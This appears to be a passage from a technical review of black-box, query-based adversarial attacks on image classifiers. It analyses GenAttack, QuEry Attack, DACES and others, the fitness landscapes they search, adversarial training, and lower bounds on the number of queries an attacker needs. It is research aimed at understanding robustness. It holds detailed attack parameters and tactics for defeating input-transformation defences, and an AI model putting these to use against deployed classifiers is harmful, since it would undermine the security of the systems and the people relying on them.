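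The printed rule for crossover appears to contain a mistake. It takes each value from the first parent with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the parents' fitness values. Both are negative throughout the search, because fitness is positive only when p exceeds one half, and by then the attack has succeeded. If f₁ is −2 and f₂ is −8, the first parent is fitter but supplies only 20% of the child's values on average. The paper also calls these shares "selection probabilities", and replacing f₁ and f₂ with the selection probabilities from step 4 would correct the formula.

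For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues used a population of six, with ρ = 0.05 and α = 1. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05, a mutation changes about 154 of the image's 3,072 values and moves the image an L2 distance of about 0.36. Crossover between two of the starting images puts the child about 1.6 from each parent. These distances are more than a thousand times HopSkipJump's typical probe radius, so a fine ripple in the scores affects GenAttack only if its amplitude is large enough to change which child scores best.

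The attack needed two additions for ImageNet, whose pictures have far more pixels. First, it searches for a small noise pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, so neighbouring pixels change together. The pattern's size was 96, presumably meaning 96 by 96 pixels, which reduces the search from 268,203 numbers to 27,648. Second, it lowers the mutation settings when the search stalls. They start at ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, and both fall by 10% whenever 100 generations pass without improving the best image's fitness, down to minimums of 0.1 and 0.15.

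### GenAttack's results in 2018

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target class for each image. They compared GenAttack with ZOO, which estimates the slope for individual input numbers. The medians cover successful attacks only:

| Classifier | Limit δ | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: queries |
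|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

Without the smaller grid and the adaptive mutation, GenAttack needed 97,493 queries on the ordinary Inception-v3, about nine times as many as with them. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two additions.

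ZOO's query count makes gradient estimation look much worse than it is. Alzantot and colleagues list a median of 14,737 queries on the same network for NES, which changes all the input numbers at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues give a figure of 11,550 for NES at the same limit, almost the same as GenAttack's. Avoiding gradients therefore made little difference to the number of queries.

The network in the last row was trained on adversarial examples made for other networks. GenAttack needed about twice as many queries against it, but the query count doesn't show whether the boundary was farther away or harder to find.

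Alzantot and colleagues also attacked networks that alter each image before classifying it. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels and JPEG compression discards fine detail, and neither has a useful gradient. Total variance minimisation (TVM) drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same image gets a different score each time.

| Defence | Limit δ | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: queries |
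|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
| TVM | 0.15 | 70% | 5,888 × 32 | – | – |

ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression. Alzantot and colleagues credit GenAttack's success to its gradient-free, population-based search, but the size of its steps may matter more. Removing three of eight bits leaves 32 levels, about 0.032 apart. Two ZOO queries differ by 0.0002 in a single number, so both usually round to the same level and return the same score. A GenAttack mutation on ImageNet initially changes about half the numbers in its noise pattern by up to 0.02 each, which moves many pixels to a new level. The defence therefore flattens the scores over the small distances between ZOO's queries but leaves a usable slope over the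 larger distances that GenAttack covers.

Against TVM, the attack queried every image 32 times and averaged the fitness, which brought the median number of queries to about 188,000. It counted a success only if the classifier chose the target class three times in a row. The defence cut the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40% unless the network was retrained.

### Why children have to inherit their parents' fitness

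Suppose a genetic algorithm makes six mutated copies of an image, its children, and the fittest becomes the next parent. Part of the difference between a child's fitness and its parent's comes from the broad slope of the fitness function, and the child passes this part on to its own children. The rest comes from roughness over distances shorter than a mutation, so the next mutation replaces it with a new random value.

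If all the variation is heritable and normally distributed, the best of six children is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the next generation starts from there. If roughness then adds three times as much variance as the heritable part, the total standard deviation doubles, and the best child appears to be 2.53 heritable standard deviations above the mean. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so only a quarter of the lead, 0.63, is heritable. The rest disappears in the next generation, and the search makes half as much progress for the same number of queries.

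Restoring the original gain of 1.27 by enlarging the population would take more than 100 children per generation, while running twice as many generations of six children only doubles the number of queries.

A little roughness is enough to have this effect, because most of a random mutation is perpendicular to the gradient. A mutation of length 0.36 in 3,072 dimensions typically moves only about 0.0065 along the gradient. If the fitness has a slope of 1, the heritable part of its variation has a standard deviation of 0.0065, and roughness with a standard deviation of just 0.011 makes up three quarters of the total variance. A search that keeps only the best of six mutated children would need about 25 generations on the smooth function and 49 on the rough one to reach a flat boundary 0.2 away.

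Smaller mutations can make the problem worse. If mutations shrink by half but are still longer than the ripples, the heritable standard deviation halves while the rough part stays the same, so the heritable share of the variance falls from 25% to about 8%. GenAttack's adaptive rule shrinks mutations whenever progress stops, so it could slow the search further on a rough function. Once mutations are shorter than the ripples, children also inherit the height of the ripple, but the search may then climb only to the nearest small peak.

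Elitism also causes difficulty because an image on a narrow fitness peak stays in the population until a child beats it, even if most of its children are worse. The best fitness then doesn't rise, so the adaptive rule shrinks the mutations.

Random noise from a defence such as TVM also adds variation that children don't inherit. If an attacker queries the same image 32 times and averages the scores, the variance of this noise falls to 1/32 of its original value. Repeating a query doesn't help against a fixed ripple, because the classifier returns the same score every time. The attacker would have to average over different nearby images, as NES does.

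Crossover needs smoothness for another reason. If the fitness is linear, a child that takes half its values from each parent has, on average, a fitness halfway between theirs. Curvature can break this pattern. Suppose the fitness includes the product of the changes to two pixels. If one parent raises both pixels by 0.05 and the other lowers both by 0.05, the product is 0.0025 in each parent, but −0.0025 in a child that takes one pixel from each. The effect of one pair is small, but an image has millions of pairs. A small gradient-Lipschitz constant L limits their total effect, just as it limits how much a later change can undo an earlier one in a random search.

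### Rugged landscapes and flat ones

Researchers in evolutionary computing describe search problems in terms of a fitness landscape. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi, 2020) defines a landscape by the set of possible solutions, the fitness function, and a rule for which solutions are neighbours. Two solutions are usually neighbours if one mutation turns one into the other. A classifier therefore doesn't have a single landscape, because changing the fitness function or the size of the mutations changes the landscape even if the network stays the same.

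A landscape is rugged if neighbours have weakly related fitness. *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications* (2021), which applies a genetic algorithm to radio engineering, adds that the number of local peaks increases with ruggedness. The usual measure is autocorrelation. The researcher takes a long walk of repeated mutations, records the fitness f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and calculates

autocorrelation = Σ (fₜ − f̄)(fₜ₊₁ − f̄) / Σ (fₜ − f̄)²

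where f̄ is the average fitness on the walk. A value near 1 means that neighbours have similar fitness, and a value near 0 means that one neighbour's fitness is a poor guide to the other's.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested this measure on a genetic algorithm that designs neural networks. On MNIST, the difficulty of the search depended on the type of mutation. Mutations that changed a network's training settings or layer parameters made the search easy, and the autocorrelation was mostly above the researchers' threshold of 0.15. Mutations that added or removed layers made the search harder, and the autocorrelation was lower, especially between solutions four steps apart.

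Autocorrelation can understate how much roughness affects an attack, because it compares roughness with the variation along the whole walk rather than the variation among one parent's children. Suppose the broad part of the fitness has a standard deviation of 10 over a long walk but changes by only about 1 per step, and the rough part has a variance of 3. The autocorrelation is about 0.97, yet three quarters of the variance among one parent's children is rough, as in the example above. A more direct test is to mutate one image many times, then mutate each child once to produce a grandchild. The slope of the line that best predicts the grandchildren's fitness from the children's estimates the heritable share.

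A landscape can also be flat, which researchers call neutral. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) measures neutrality as the share of steps on a walk that change the fitness by at most a small amount ε. Neutrality needs a separate measure because autocorrelation is undefined on a completely flat walk, where both sums in its formula are zero. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) warns that ruggedness alone may not describe a landscape with plateaus.

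| Landscape | Autocorrelation | Share of neutral steps | What selection achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | high | low | picks children whose advantage lasts |
| Rugged | low | low | picks children whose advantage mostly disappears |
| Completely flat | undefined | 100% | picks at random |

Targeted attacks can start on a plateau. If a service rounds probabilities to four decimal places and the target class has a probability of 0.00002, every image in the starting population gets a score of zero. GenAttack then can't rank the images, and its fitness formula calls for the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. If the attacker replaces zero with a tiny constant, all the images have the same fitness and an equal chance of becoming parents, so the population drifts at random.

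A search on a plateau may still drift to a portal, which *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines as a point on the plateau with at least one neighbour of higher fitness. Larger mutations let the search reach farther, so GenAttack's rule of shrinking mutations when progress stops is a poor fit for a wide plateau.

### Ranking and rescaled scores

Some genetic algorithms use only the order of the fitness values, as random search does. In tournament selection, for example, the algorithm picks a few images at random and makes the fittest one a parent. Replacing every fitness value f with 10f, f³ or any other function that always rises with f doesn't change the winner, except where rounding creates ties.

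GenAttack's selection depends on the size of the differences in fitness. At a temperature of 1, if two images have fitness values of −4 and −5, GenAttack draws the fitter one 73% of the time. If the values are ten times larger, at −40 and −50, it draws the fitter one more than 99.99% of the time, and the population quickly fills with copies of one image. If they are ten times smaller, it draws the fitter one 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. The attacker can correct for a constant factor by changing the temperature, but no single temperature corrects for a function that stretches some differences and compresses others.

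Rescaling the logits, however, can also change the order of the fitness values. Suppose one image has a single rival class whose logit is 2 above the target's, while another has nine rivals that are each 1 above it. GenAttack's formula gives the first image the higher fitness, but if the network multiplies all its logits by ten, the second gets the higher fitness. An attacker who ranks images by the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit would get the same order before and after the multiplication.

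The one-pixel attack selects candidates only by comparing their fitness. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), it starts with 400 candidates, each with a pixel's position and a new colour. Random changes to each candidate produce a child, and the fitter of the two survives. The attack fooled three networks on 70.97% of the tested images by changing one pixel in each.

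Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) use tournament selection in QuEry Attack, which they present in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. They note that algorithms now use GenAttack's kind of selection less often because of "known problems". But rescaling the logits still partly affects QuEry Attack, because its fitness adds the L2 length of the perturbation to the margin between the logits. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the length count for a tenth as much relative to the margin.

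QuEry Attack also borrows its starting stripes and square-shaped changes from Square Attack, which keeps only one image. This makes the two a useful comparison. With an L-infinity limit of 6/255, or about 0.024, the medians over 200 images were:

| Classifier | QuEry Attack: success | QuEry Attack: queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
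| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| Inception-v3, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |

On ImageNet, the population and crossover made little difference. On CIFAR-10, each attack succeeded more often on one of the two networks. Most of QuEry Attack's efficiency therefore seems to come from the shape of its changes to the image, as in Square Attack.

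### A rough spike can itself be a success

Roughness can make a misclassification more likely even though it slows the climb towards the boundary, because an attacker needs only one misclassified image, and that image's gain in fitness doesn't need to be heritable. In the earlier example, suppose the parent is 2 heritable standard deviations short of a misclassification. With smooth fitness, each of its six children has a 2.3% chance of crossing the boundary, and the chance that at least one does is 13%. The added roughness doubles the standard deviation of the children's fitness, which raises each child's chance to 16% and the chance that at least one succeeds to 65%.

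Roughness helps the search only when the parent is close to the decision boundary. If the parent is 10 heritable standard deviations short of it, a child has less than a one in a million chance of crossing with or without the roughness, and the slower climb that roughness causes matters more. The same roughness can therefore make images far from the boundary harder to attack and those near it easier.

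This works only if the roughness affects the classifier's decisions. If a spike appears in the reported scores but the predicted class stays the same, the image looks promising to the attacker but doesn't fool the classifier.

### Evolutionary attacks since 2025

Several recent papers describe the landscapes of evolutionary attacks as rugged or full of local peaks, but none of those discussed here measured the correlation between neighbours. Their evidence consists of fitness curves, repeated runs and general arguments.

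Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched for inputs to an image generator instead of changes to a photograph. The generator received a class label and a list of numbers, and the algorithm evolved the numbers until the classifier gave the generated image a different label. The average fitness rose along a smooth curve for MNIST and a noisier one for CIFAR-10. Nesmachnow and Toutouh suggest that this difference points to "a more rugged fitness landscape" for CIFAR-10.

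The curves are weak evidence for that because they show the average fitness of whole populations, not the relation between parents and children. The two experiments also used different generators, classifiers, population sizes and crossover rates, any of which could affect the noise. CIFAR-10 was also easier to attack, with up to 75% of the generated images fooling the classifier, compared with 35% for MNIST. The search had no limit on distance from an original image, so these rates aren't comparable with GenAttack's.

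Another of their results fits the idea of a more rugged landscape somewhat better. A local search that restarted when it got stuck found 27% fewer successful images than the genetic algorithm on CIFAR-10 and 22% fewer on MNIST. A rugged landscape with many local peaks could produce this gap, but the difference between the two datasets is small, and the results for individual digits ranged from 8% to 61%.

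Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to examining the landscape itself. They ran a local search on the same image many times with different random seeds. Each run raised randomly chosen pixel values until the classifier made a mistake, then reduced each change as far as possible. The runs ended with different perturbations and fitness values, so they conclude that the landscape has many local peaks.

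However, a linear classifier would give the same result. The search stops raising pixel values as soon as it crosses the boundary, and many combinations of pixels can move an image across a flat boundary. Different runs would therefore stop at different points on the boundary even if the margin function had no curvature.

They also compared seven population-based methods, including a genetic algorithm, and found that the choice of fitness function greatly affected the success rate. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 57% of images when the fitness function ignored the size of the perturbation. All of these successes were already in the random starting population, so evolution added none. With a small penalty on size, the success rate was 97%, the highest of the seven methods. Both tests used the same classifier and therefore the same decision boundary.

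*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness function that combines the strength of an attack with a penalty for the size of its perturbation. The penalty lets the algorithm rank images even when the classifier gives the same output for all of them, but the ranking then favours images closer to the original, which leads the search away from the boundary.

This problem is most serious for label-only attacks. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, which minimises the L2 distance from the original image and adds a large penalty if the classifier is still right. If every candidate is still correctly classified, they all receive the same penalty and the labels give no guidance. DACES therefore keeps its search centred on the original image and widens it every generation until it finds a misclassified candidate. This suits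 a plateau much better than GenAttack's approach, which narrows the search when progress stalls.

DACES uses a version of CMA-ES, a method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the best ones. Each generation has 23 candidates. Only a candidate's rank determines its weight in setting the new centre, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the weights. To save queries, DACES starts by testing only the candidate closest to the original, then tests about six, and finally the whole generation as the search nears the boundary. This allowed 80% more generations on the same query budget.

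Among misclassified images, the fitness is the distance from the original, which changes smoothly and can be calculated without a query. The penalty for correctly classified images makes the fitness change abruptly at the boundary, so Duwe and colleagues' statement that label-only replies create "rugged loss landscapes" is accurate only near it. Fitness along a walk would have a high autocorrelation if the walk stayed on one side of the boundary and a low one if it crossed often.

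They compared the attacks by adding up the perturbation size over the whole query budget, so lower totals are better. DACES had the lowest average on seven ImageNet networks, at 146,325, compared with 186,050 for HopSkipJump and 303,547 for CGBA-H. But CGBA-H beat DACES on three of the seven, and its total on an ordinary ResNet-50 was about three times HopSkipJump's. Reza and colleagues had found that CGBA-H reached much smaller distances than HopSkipJump on that type of network, so DACES's lead may partly reflect a problem with the CGBA-H runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, DACES came third on average, despite the abstract's claim that it had the best average there too.

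*MLA-CoE* (2026) aims to make evolutionary attacks use fewer queries and converge faster on classifiers that assign several labels to one image. It reduces the number of values to search, divides them into groups, and evolves a separate population for each group. It then combines candidates from different groups to evaluate them. The paper reports higher success rates and fewer queries than two earlier label-only attacks. Dividing the problem works best when a change in one group has little effect on the value of a change in another. Crossover requires the same property.

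When a genetic attack needs more queries, the cause may be a more distant decision boundary rather than a rougher landscape. In an earlier experiment, *Unmasking the Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning Models* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) tested a genetic attack with a budget of 1,000 queries on networks of different depths. Within each family of networks, deeper ones were harder to attack and required more queries. Three other attacks also needed larger changes to fool the deeper networks, which suggests that the boundary was farther away. That distance could explain the extra queries even if the landscape was no rougher.

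## Are smoother, adversarially trained classifiers easier to attack by query?

Adversarial training has opposing effects on query attacks. It moves the decision boundary away from the inputs, so fewer misclassified inputs lie within the attacker's perturbation limit. It also flattens the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues measured, which should make the remaining misclassified inputs easier to find.

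Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write the goal of the standard method as

minimise over θ: the average over training images of max ℓ(x + δ; θ), for all δ no larger than ε

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for the loss and ε for the size limit. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a white-box attack instead. It starts from a random δ, takes a step that raises the loss, cuts back any number that has passed the limit, and repeats. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps per image. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point the attack found.

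Training can lower this loss by moving the boundary beyond ε or by masking gradients. Gowal and colleagues warn that training against attacks of fewer than seven steps often causes gradient masking. One of their networks, trained with a variant called MART, was 71.08% accurate against a 20-step attack but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks. So an adversarially trained network isn't always smooth. Smooth activation functions don't guarantee robustness either. The smooth function Swish gave the best results in their tests, but other smooth functions didn't necessarily improve on ReLU.

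### The argument that a flatter boundary helps the attacker

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, who had also worked on GeoDA, argued in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* that adversarial training can make classifiers easier to attack by query. Label-only attackers estimate the normal to the decision boundary at one point and then rely on that estimate some distance away. The flatter the boundary, the more closely the normals at different points agree. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, so each query should give the attacker more information.

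One study ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 300 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly. It recorded the L2 length of the perturbation as the number of queries grew. At every query budget, the perturbations were longer on the adversarially trained network, so the images' greater distance from its decision boundary outweighed any help the attacks got from the boundary's flatness.

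A white-box test on 1,000 images separates the two effects more clearly. The test used DeepFool, an attack that replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, moves the image to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 length of the perturbation | 0.209 | 3.618 |
| Median number of iterations | 4 | 2 |
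| Largest number of iterations | 15 | 4 |

The boundary of the adversarially trained network was about 17 times farther away, yet DeepFool reached it in half as many iterations. This is good evidence that the margin function is closer to linear. We can't infer from this how many queries a black-box attacker would save, because DeepFool gets an exact gradient at every step.

The paper's main claim rests on the "robustness gain", the perturbation length on the adversarially trained network divided by the length on the ordinary one. The gain was about 17 for DeepFool, a white-box attack. It was lower for the label-only attacks and rose with the number of queries. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai conclude that adversarial training protects less well against realistic attackers than against white-box ones.

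The gain would follow this pattern even if flatness made no difference. A label-only attack starts far from the image, so early on its perturbation is much longer than the boundary distance on both networks. Suppose the excess, meaning the perturbation length minus the boundary distance, is always the same on the two networks, and take DeepFool's lengths as the boundary distances:

| Excess | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Robustness gain |
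|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.209 | 13.618 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 4.618 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 3.718 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17 |

Although the search is equally hard on both networks here, the gain climbs from near 1 to 17 as the attack proceeds. So a low gain after a few hundred queries mostly means the attack hasn't finished.

Comparing HopSkipJump with GeoDA gives better evidence for the flatness argument. The two attacks found perturbations of almost the same length on the ordinary network, but GeoDA's were much shorter on the adversarially trained one. Boundary distance can't explain this, since both attacks searched the same boundary, but GeoDA's reliance on a flat boundary could. The attacks also differ in probe radius and in how they divide queries between rounds, so flatness may not be the whole explanation. Among score-based attacks, Tran and colleagues' BABIES also had its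 largest lead on adversarially trained classifiers.

A smoother boundary probably helps the attacker less in estimating the normal than in using it. HopSkipJump's probes are too short for broad curvature to matter much, but GeoDA moves a long way along the normal, and its convergence guarantee requires κr, the curvature κ times the distance r to the boundary, to be below 1. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the image, which makes this condition harder to meet. If κ is 0.5 for both networks, then at the distances measured with DeepFool, κr is about 0.1 for the ordinary network and 1.8 for the adversarially trained one. Curvature would have to fall by a factor of 17 to keep κr the same. Sun's ImageNet estimates suggest a fall of roughly that size, so the lower curvature could nearly cancel the effect of the greater distance, but those estimates come from different networks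 and from targeted attacks far from the image.

One detail of Sun's method suggests that attacks aren't faster on robust networks. Sun ran the curvature-measuring attack for 20 iterations on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 30 on the robust ones, and for 40 and 60 respectively on ImageNet, citing a difference in convergence speed. Sun doesn't report those speeds.

### Faster convergence, fewer successes

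A classifier can be easier to search and still be safer. Suppose a label-only attack starts at a distance of 20 from the original image, and the attacker may change the image by at most 0.5. Every 100 queries cut the excess over the smallest distance that changes the label by 20% on an ordinary network and by 50% on a robust one with a flatter boundary.

| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
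| Boundary distance | 0.2 | 2 |
| Queries to come within 10% of the boundary distance | 3,100 | 700 |
| Queries to get below the limit of 0.5 | 1,900 | impossible |

Now suppose that one image in ten has a boundary distance of 0.4 on the robust network instead of 2. The attack gets below the limit on those images after 800 queries. With a budget of 2,000 queries, the attack success rate is 100% on the ordinary network and 10% on the robust one.

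With a budget of 1,000 queries, the order reverses. The attack succeeds on 10% of the robust network's images but on none of the ordinary network's, where its perturbations are still about 2.3 long. Adversarial training could therefore be harmful against an attacker with few queries if it speeds up the search enough. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai saw no such reversal in perturbation length at any budget, so the gain in search speed on their robust network must have been smaller than in this example.

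The 10% criterion also favors a distant boundary, regardless of flatness, because ten percent of 2 is a looser target than ten percent of 0.2. If the excess on the robust network shrank to only 80% of its value every 100 queries, as it does on the ordinary network, the attack would need 2,100 queries, still fewer than the 3,100 on the ordinary network. Of the 2,400 queries saved in the table, 1,000 come from the looser target and 1,400 from the faster search.

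### Success rates on robust ImageNet classifiers

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured the success of 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a fixed L-infinity limit of 4/255 (about 0.016). Nine were transfer attacks. Two, Square Attack and SignFlip, used only the target's outputs, with up to 1,000 queries. The other two combined queries with substitute models. TREMBA searches a compressed space of perturbations learned from substitutes, and BASES adjusts the weight of each substitute in a group according to the target's outputs.

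| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.04% | 16.06% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.29% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% |

The 79.04% figure should be treated with caution because the paper also gives 79% as Square Attack's success rate for an unnamed network, at a limit of 16/255 with twice as many queries. But none of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 17% of images against the adversarially trained network at 4/255. If flatness helped these attacks, it helped far too little to make up for the greater distance.

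Changing the perturbation size limit and the query budget separately suggests why the attacks failed. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled TREMBA's queries, from about 4,000 to 16,000, its success rate against the robust network rose only from 3.56% to 5.24%. When they quadrupled the size limit instead, it rose to 32.67%. A distant boundary would produce this pattern. But the extra queries may also have helped little because TREMBA learned its perturbations from ordinary substitute models, so its search space may contain few directions that work on a robust network.

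Square Attack uses no substitute models, so its results give a more direct estimate of how often the search itself fails. Djilani and colleagues also list success rates for AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of mostly white-box attacks. If AutoAttack fools a network on 43.84% of images, then at least that share has a misclassified input within the limit. Dividing Square Attack's success rate by AutoAttack's gives the share of these images on which 1,000 queries were enough. For the ordinary ResNet-50, Sun lists a robust accuracy of zero, so every image counts as having a misclassified input within the limit.

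| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Square Attack as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | about 100% | 79.04% | 79% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 41% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 37% |
| Robust WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 35% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 32% |
| Robust Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 33% |

Square Attack missed a fifth of the reachable images on the ordinary network and about two thirds on the robust ones. Robust networks can still be easier to search, because the perturbation limit leaves less room for error on them. On the ordinary network, the boundary is usually far inside the limit, so a crude perturbation is good enough. Many reachable images on a robust network have a boundary only just inside the limit, so the attacker has to find nearly the best direction. To compare the searches fairly, researchers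 would have to give each image a limit in proportion to its own boundary distance.

Among the robust networks, the share varies much less than the success rates. From ResNet-18 to Swin-L, both attacks' success rates fall by about half or more, while the share falls only from 41% to 33%. Most of the difference in Square Attack's success therefore reflects how many images have a boundary within the limit.

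The last two networks in the table combine adversarial training with extensive data augmentation and pretraining, which gave the best protection of the defences tested. Djilani and colleagues also tested a network that combines a robust model with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded on this network 25.48% of the time, slightly less often than on Swin-L, but BASES succeeded 4.77% of the time, almost four times its 1.26% rate on Swin-L. They suggest that this is because the ordinary model in the combined network resembles the attacker's substitutes.

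The choice of substitute models also explains some of the low success rates for the transfer and combined attacks. BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when Djilani and colleagues added robust models to its substitutes, even though the target's smoothness was the same in both tests.

Later studies don't settle the question because they compare attacks rather than classifiers. The 2025 edition of *BlackboxBench* ran 29 query attacks on 14 networks, five of them adversarially trained, and ranked the attacks by success rate and number of queries. Its best score-based and label-only attacks both use substitute models, so their results on a robust target depend partly on how the attacker trained them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, reports that DPAttack beat earlier label-only attacks on ordinary and adversarially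 trained networks.

### How many queries must any attacker send?

The experiments above test particular attacks, and a better attack might need far fewer queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved lower bounds that hold for every label-only attacker.

The attacker in this setting has unlimited computing power and knows the true labels, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or the algorithm's random choices. After sending q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns every input a perturbation of length at most ε. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, for at least 99% of training sets, cause at least half as many misclassifications as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could.

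The central proof counts the possible replies. With two classes, each reply is one of two labels, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of replies. The attacker therefore chooses among at most 2^q rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers on which any single rule works. All the attacker's rules together work on a share of at most 2^q × s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

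q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

If no rule works on more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Guaranteeing at least 1,000 queries would require s to be below about 10⁻³⁰¹. The bound is weaker for score-based attacks because a 32-bit score can take up to 2³² values, so the same counting argument guarantees only at least one query instead of 20.

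Głuch and Urbanke describe s as a measure of the decision boundary's "entropy", which here means how uncertain the attacker is, before making any queries, about which boundary training produced.

In one example, a rough decision boundary seems to make a classifier harder to attack by query. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary zigzags between the segments and cuts into one of them wherever training examples are sparse. The position of each cut depends only on nearby examples, so a query in one place reveals nothing about distant cuts. An attacker who wants to find nearly all the possible misclassifications therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the learning algorithm fits a straight line instead,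 two binary searches find two points on the line, which are enough to determine it, however many training examples there were.

But the boundary's zigzags protect the classifier only because the attacker doesn't know where they are. If the defender published the training examples, the zigzags would stay the same, but an attacker could compute every perturbation without sending a query.

Głuch and Urbanke's other main example has a smooth boundary. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions, and a network with quadratic activation functions learns an ellipsoid between them. The data look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to produce the ellipsoid in any orientation, and the attacker has to find that orientation. They studied a simplified version in which the classifier's errors fill a single cap of one sphere, facing a random direction. They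 proved that an attacker who wants nearly all the possible misclassifications needs a number of queries proportional to d. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, they expect about d² queries to be enough.

Entropy describes the whole set of boundaries that training might produce, while continuity, the Lipschitz constant M, the gradient-Lipschitz constant L and boundary curvature all describe one trained classifier. So entropy does not measure roughness in any sense that matters to a search algorithm. A flat boundary can have high entropy if its orientation is unknown, and roughness adds entropy only if it changes unpredictably from one training run to the next.

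Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error rate and η the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could get misclassified. The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)), so halving the error rate raises the bound by one query. The constant C is chosen so that, at any point the attacker can reach, the probability of misclassification over random training sets is at most Cδ. With η = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and C = 1, the bound is 18 queries. If every training run produces errors in the same places, C is so large that the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum number of queries.

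Ordinary image classifiers seem to share many of their errors. LGV, one of the transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues tested, fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images without querying it. That is well over half of what an attacker with full knowledge of the network could achieve, which suggests that the query complexity of such networks is close to zero. The test doesn't match the theory exactly, because the attacker's substitute was trained on the same ImageNet images as the target, and Głuch and Urbanke assume the attacker doesn't know the training images. Robust networks may have a higher query complexity. Against the robust Swin-L, the best transfer attack with a robust substitute succeeded on 8.95% of images, about a third of AutoAttack's rate.

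Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds entropy to any classifier. It combines random partitions of the input space with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The defended classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the original, and its query complexity is at least proportional to the distance between the classes divided by (√d × ε). For 3,072 input dimensions, classes 5 apart and an ε of 0.01, that ratio is about 9. The guarantee is small, but the defence uses smoothing to raise the number of queries an attacker needs.

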